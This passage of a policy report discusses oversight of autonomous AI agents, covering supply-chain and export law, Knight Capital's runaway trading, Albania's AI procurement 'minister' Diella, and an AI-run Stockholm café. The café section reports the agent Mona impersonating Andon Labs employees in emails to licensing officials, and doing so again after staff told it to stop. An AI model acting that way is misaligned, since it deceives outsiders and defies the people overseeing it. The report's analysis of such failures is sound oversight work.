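Other laws restrict which suppliers a company can use, whether a person or an agent chooses them. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. In 2025 the US government added copper to its priority sectors for enforcement. The invented company's agent could switch to a cheaper copper supplier in two minutes, but customs officers could then hold the shipment for weeks while the company's staff look for records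 from the mine and the smelter.

The EU has passed its own ban on products made with forced labour, which will apply to companies of every size from December 2027. Its broader due diligence directive requires companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit that directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and to start applying it in July 2029. The invented company is almost certainly too small to be covered by the directive.

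Export controls cover the buyer's end of the supply chain. Under US rules, even an ordinary product can need a licence if the exporter knows the buyer will use it for certain weapons or military purposes. The EU has similar rules for some uses. Exporters therefore ask for end-use statements and watch for warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final recipient or a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business.

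It isn't clear what a company "knows" when only its AI agent has read the customer's emails. The US definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and allows officials to infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A company that gives its agent all the customer correspondence and makes sure nobody reads the logs would be taking a serious legal risk. A company could reduce this risk by having the agent pass every warning sign to a trained employee who can stop the shipment.

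None of these laws requires an operation to report how much of its output it uses for its own AI system. If the invented company's system keeps 1,500 cooling units a month for its servers, no unit crosses a border or reaches a suspicious buyer. The owners would have to ask for the monthly figure themselves.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In share trading, unchecked orders can ruin a company quickly. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital was using new software to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers, and nobody else had checked the work. The eighth server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using years before, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on.

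The old function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, Knight was handling just 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes, its system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had checks that could have helped. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

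A person couldn't have approved these trades one by one, since the system made almost 1,500 a second. A US rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to automatically block orders that exceeded set financial limits or appeared to be mistakes, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. EU rules require firms to run similar checks on each order's price, value and volume before sending it, to be able to cancel all open orders at once, and to generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it.

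Physical supply chains are slower than stock exchanges and give people more chances to intervene. A factory can't deliver 4 million fans in 45 minutes, and its sales staff would probably phone to confirm the order first. The buyer may also be able to cancel before the goods ship. A mistaken order for fans affects far fewer outsiders than a flood of orders on a stock exchange, so governments have less reason to regulate such orders.

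But a slow error can last longer. Knight's losses were obvious within the hour, whereas surplus circuit boards can sit in a warehouse for months, still valued in the accounts at their full purchase price. Knight could also sell its unwanted shares quickly, though at a loss, while a manufacturer may find no buyer for boards made to its own design.

The invented company could copy the automatic limits at little cost. Knight's $2 million limit shows why software should enforce these limits. But like other spending caps, they wouldn't control own use.

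### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government appears to have given an AI system far more authority than any company described so far has. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI assistant called Diella as the minister for public procurement. Diella had previously helped citizens use the government's online services. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government did not explain how people would oversee Diella or prevent anyone from manipulating it.

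Diella's real authority seems to have been much smaller. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for how it worked, so a person still answered for it. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, which suggests it was not yet doing the job when she spoke.

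24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the government introduced a new model of centralised purchasing in November 2026, which Diella presented in a video message. At the presentation, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to what people said when he first proposed the idea, anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. Diella had been appointed fourteen months earlier, but none of these reports names a contract it has awarded or a bid it has rejected.

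Losing bidders could be good reviewers because they know the trade and have a strong reason to check the award closely, but they will look mainly for unfairness to themselves. If an official writes the requirements so that only one firm can meet them, there may be no losing bidder to complain.

The people who build the system also need checking. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Sula's (2026) *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* goes further, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove guilt, but software that can't take a bribe offers little protection if corrupt officials choose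 its settings or write the tenders.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about welfare benefits, policing and migration, but not public purchasing. MIR Online's suggestion that the Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk is therefore too broad. Albania also isn't an EU member, so it has to design its own review.

### How Swedish authorities checked the café

The Stockholm café's AI agent, Mona, dealt directly with an outside authority when it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It could apply by itself because the police service didn't ask for BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals. Many Swedish services do ask for BankID, and an AI agent can't get one, so a person has to take part.

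The police then reviewed the application. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona had drawn the seating sketch without having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision, and Mona later got the permit. The identity check was missing, but an official who read the application found the mistake.

PYMNTS reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. An official would have needed something like BankID to detect the deception.

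In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, but he doesn't say what the inspectors examined. Andon Labs formally employs the baristas, so the inspectors had an ordinary company to hold responsible. Passing the inspection is some evidence about working conditions but none about purchasing, because no authority had a reason to ask about the 6,000 napkins.

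The EU AI Act will make a similar distinction from December 2027. Its high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants, as Mona did when it hired the baristas. The Act could therefore require human oversight when Mona recruits staff but not when it orders eggs.

Willison objects that the experiment wasted the time of people who never agreed to take part. The police had to assess an invented sketch, and Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its orders. He wants a person at the company to check messages and actions that affect outsiders. The company that benefits from the agent would then do the work of catching its mistakes, instead of outsiders.

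### Small firms and duties scaled to risk

Mandatory review costs small firms proportionally more. If an outside audit costs $20,000 a year, it adds 4% to the supply costs of a firm that buys $500,000 of supplies, but only 0.04% for one that buys $50 million. The small firm may also have no separate finance department because one person handles both finance and purchasing. Such a firm might give up a useful agent, or use one without telling anyone.

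EU lawmakers accepted part of this objection in 2026. They weakened the duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. The EU also lets small and medium-sized developers of high-risk systems file simpler technical documents and adapt their quality controls to their size, but these developers must still provide the level of protection that the Act requires.

A better solution is to base the duties on what a system can do. A bakery's agent that orders flour within a $500 limit needs no outside audit. An equally small firm needs one if its agent buys explosives or controls a town's water treatment, because the possible harm doesn't depend on the firm's size.

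Headcount is an especially poor threshold for automated companies. The EU's due diligence directive would not cover an EU company with ten employees and €2 billion in turnover, because it applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees as well as high turnover. A threshold based on how much money the system can commit on its own, or on how dangerous its goods are, would still cover that company.

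When duties depend on risk, someone still has to assess the risk, and a company has a reason to rate its own system as harmless. The AI Act addresses this in a way that takes fairly little work. If a developer decides that its system isn't high-risk even though it falls under one of the listed sensitive uses, the developer must write down its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. A small firm could do the same for its purchasing agent in a page or two, stating what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and who can stop it.
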